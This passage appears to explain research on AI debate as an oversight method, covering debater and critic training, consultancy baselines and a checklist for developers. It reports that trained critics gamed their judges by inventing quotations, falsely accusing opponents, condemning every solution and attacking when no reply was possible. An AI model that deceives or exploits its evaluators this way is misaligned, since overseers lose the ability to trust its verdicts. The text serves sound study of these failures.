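The debater became more persuasive, and best-of-N made it even more persuasive. The judge's accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, while the accuracy of a judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%. The rise came from training the judge, since these figures average over the same set of debaters. For any one version of the judge, more persuasive debaters did not clearly lead to higher accuracy.

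Arnesen and colleagues trained their judge first, on human verdicts, and then left it unchanged. They trained the debater, Llama 3 8B, in four steps:

1. They fine-tuned it on transcripts of earlier debates by people and GPT-4 models.
2. In new debates, one side wrote two versions of its speech each time it spoke. Over two rounds, this produced four transcripts and three pairs of competing speeches.
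3. The score of each speech was the judge's confidence in that side at the end, averaged over the transcripts containing the speech.
4. They trained the model to prefer the higher-scoring speech in each pair.

The last step used a variant of direct preference optimization, a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs. The usual version records only which output is better. Arnesen and colleagues also used the size of the difference. If two speeches have scores r₁ and r₂, the target probability of preferring the first is:

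preference = 1 / (1 + exp(−7 × (r₁ − r₂)))

Scores of 0.80 and 0.60 give a target of 80%, while scores of 0.70 and 0.69 give 52%. A nearly equal pair therefore has little influence on the debater, so small errors in the judge's confidence do less harm.

The trained debater won 82.5% of its debates against the version from step 1. Judge accuracy on 433 test questions was 4 points higher when the trained debater argued both sides. Training a consultant the same way made it more persuasive but did not improve judge accuracy.

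The number of rounds probably doesn't explain why this project succeeded and the earlier one did not. Arnesen and colleagues also trained one-round debaters, and judges were just as accurate with those. A more likely reason is the use of quotations. The Llama 3 debater quoted 96% more words from the story than it had before training, whereas Claude 2 quoted about as much as before. But two projects with different models and judges cannot establish that quotation caused the gain. If it did, the gain may not carry over to problems with nothing to quote.

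The debater's new skills seemed to work on other judges. Its win rates with the trained judge and with an untrained GPT-4o judge had a correlation of 0.98. For consultants, the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they learned tactics specific to the judge they trained against.

### How much the replies contribute

Arnesen and colleagues also compared debate with three forms of consultancy. These show which part of a debate helps the judge.

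| Protocol | What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One case for one answer | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | A case for each answer, judged separately and then combined | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both cases together, written independently | 75% |
| Debate | Both cases, with each side able to reply | 77% |

Ensembled consultancy corrects for a judge's tendency to agree with whichever consultant it hears. Suppose the judge gives answer 1 a probability of 80% after hearing a case for it, and gives answer 2 70% after hearing a case for that, which leaves 30% for answer 1. Each verdict alone agrees with the consultant. The average probability for answer 1 is (80% + 30%) / 2 = 55%, so answer 1 wins because its case was stronger. As with swapping positions, a bias that affects both verdicts equally cancels out.

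Debate beat single consultancy by 9 points, and 7 of those points remained when the judge saw a case for each side but neither side could see the other's. For these debaters, then, most of the benefit came from giving the judge both cases. Replies may not account for all of the other 2 points, because the consultants had trained without an opponent and used fewer quotations. The small contribution from replies could help explain the weak results on visible problems, where spotting an error in the other side's reasoning is one of the few things a debater can contribute.

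### Training with a critic on mathematics

The 2026 projects moved to mathematics problems that the judge could see. One debater wrote a solution and the other criticized it, with neither assigned an answer. The same model learned both roles. Success therefore meant more correct solutions as well as more accurate verdicts.

In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, the judge could solve about 67% of the problems on its own. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one, and 77.3% when the answer key supplied the reward. The researchers calculated a 99.9% probability that the critic's advantage was real, but they warn that this figure is too high because the calculation treated several solutions to the same problem as independent.

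They consider the stability of this accuracy more important than the 2-point gain. A developer with no answer key could not tell when to stop training, so a method that stays near its peak is valuable even if the peak is only slightly higher.

To detect reward hacking, Kenton and colleagues tracked the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how well verdicts match the truth. Let a be the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, b the wrong ones it rejects, c the wrong ones it accepts and d the correct ones it rejects. Then:

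MCC = (ab − cd) / √((a + c)(a + d)(b + c)(b + d))

A Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 1 means every verdict is right, and 0 means the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Suppose 74 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge that accepts 70 of the correct solutions and rejects 18 of the 26 wrong ones has an accuracy of 88% and an MCC of 0.68. If the model learns to make the judge accept everything except 2 wrong solutions, accuracy falls to 76%, which may still look acceptable, but the MCC falls to 0.24.

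The trained critic was still dishonest in some ways. One version of its prompt included an instruction to confirm correct solutions, but its reward was higher whenever the judge rejected a solution. It often conceded early in training and rarely did so later. It learned to point out skipped steps, which helped, but also to quibble over the wording of problems. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic often invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that its opponent had misread the problem.

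Some simpler remedies did not work. Reward hacking developed faster when the judge chose the better of two solutions than when it judged one at a time. In early trials, using a critic that did not learn during training worked no better than using no critic.

This last result seems to conflict with *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, in which a fixed critic provided nearly all the benefit. The results may differ because best-of-N selects solutions separately for each question, so a trick found on one question does not spread to others. A model in training can learn a trick that works across questions, and a fixed critic cannot adapt to it.

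### A critic that learns to exploit the judge

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent project that trained Qwen3-30B on an easier set of competition problems. With Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, accuracy on new problems rose more with a critic than without one, though less than with the answer key. When Qwen3-30B was also the judge, all the methods gave similar results. That judge could classify solutions almost perfectly at the start, which left little for a critic to improve.

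However, the weaker judge became much less reliable after about 50 training steps, mostly because it rejected more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong language. In the version with two replies, the critic often agreed with the solution at first and then attacked it in the final speech, when its opponent could no longer answer.

Solutions can keep improving under such a judge. Suppose 80 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 20% of the correct ones and 5% of the wrong ones. Only 35 of its verdicts are right (16 correct solutions accepted and 19 wrong ones rejected), but a correct solution is still 15 percentage points more likely to be accepted than a wrong one. The training method compared each solution's reward with the average for eight attempts at the same problem, so a general rise in rejections would mostly cancel out. However,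 the gap in acceptance rates between correct and wrong solutions could also disappear as the critic improves.

The evidence for higher accuracy is preliminary. The published comparison used one random seed, and the researchers spent more effort on the debate prompts than on the prompts for the method without a critic. They also limited each response to 768 tokens, which Kenton and colleagues believe was needed to leave the model room to improve on such easy problems.

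Neither 2026 project reported swapping positions or measuring position bias. In both, the critique responds to a solution, so swapping them would make little sense. Kenton and colleagues averaged eight verdicts per solution, while the other project reported no repeated verdicts. The final-speech attack suggests that speaking last can matter more after training than it did for the untrained debaters of 2024. Arnesen and colleagues randomized which debater the judge saw first, which prevents a consistent advantage for one side but does not measure the judge's position bias.

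### A checklist for a new setting

Before relying on a method in a new setting, a developer can run the following checks on questions with known answers.

1. **Run the naive judge on the same questions.** The method has failed if the judge does no better with the debate than alone. To measure a difference to within 3 points at an accuracy near 75%, independent tests need about 1,600 questions each. With far fewer, a result near zero is inconclusive. Comparing the two conditions question by question usually reduces the number needed.

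2. **Use a stronger baseline than single consultancy.** Give the judge two independently written cases, one for each answer. If it does equally well, the replies add nothing and the developer can leave them out. In formats where the model writes its own solution, compare the critic with extra thinking time for the solver. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, extra thinking was the better use of tokens for formal proofs, though not for code or visual puzzles.

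3. **Count concessions.** Have a model label every transcript that contains a concession, and check a sample by hand, including some transcripts without the label. Then compare methods only on questions where no debater conceded under either method. Otherwise, one method may keep more of the difficult questions than the other. If the gain disappears in this comparison, the method was producing concessions, not better judgments.

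4. **Test the order.** Put the correct answer first in exactly half the debates, and report accuracy separately for each position. Judge a random subset in both orders, and judge some debates twice in the same order. If 12% of verdicts change on repetition and 30% change after a swap, randomness accounts for a substantial part of the inconsistency. A method meant to reduce position bias has failed if the gap between these two rates stays the same.

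5. **Change who speaks last when a swap is impossible.** Compare a debate that ends with the critic's reply to one that ends with simultaneous closing statements. If the verdicts shift toward whichever side has the last word, the format is giving that side an advantage unrelated to its answer.

6. **Vary persuasiveness with the model held fixed.** Increase N in best-of-N, and have a second judge from another model family read the same debates. Selection has failed if win rates rise but the second judge's accuracy does not.

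7. **Track both kinds of error during training.** Keep a set of labeled problems out of training, and record the share of correct solutions, the share of them that the judge accepts, and the share of wrong ones it rejects. Repeat the run with several random seeds. Rising reward with falling accuracy shows that the solver is exploiting the judge. A steady fall in the acceptance of correct solutions points to the critic, even if the solutions are still improving.
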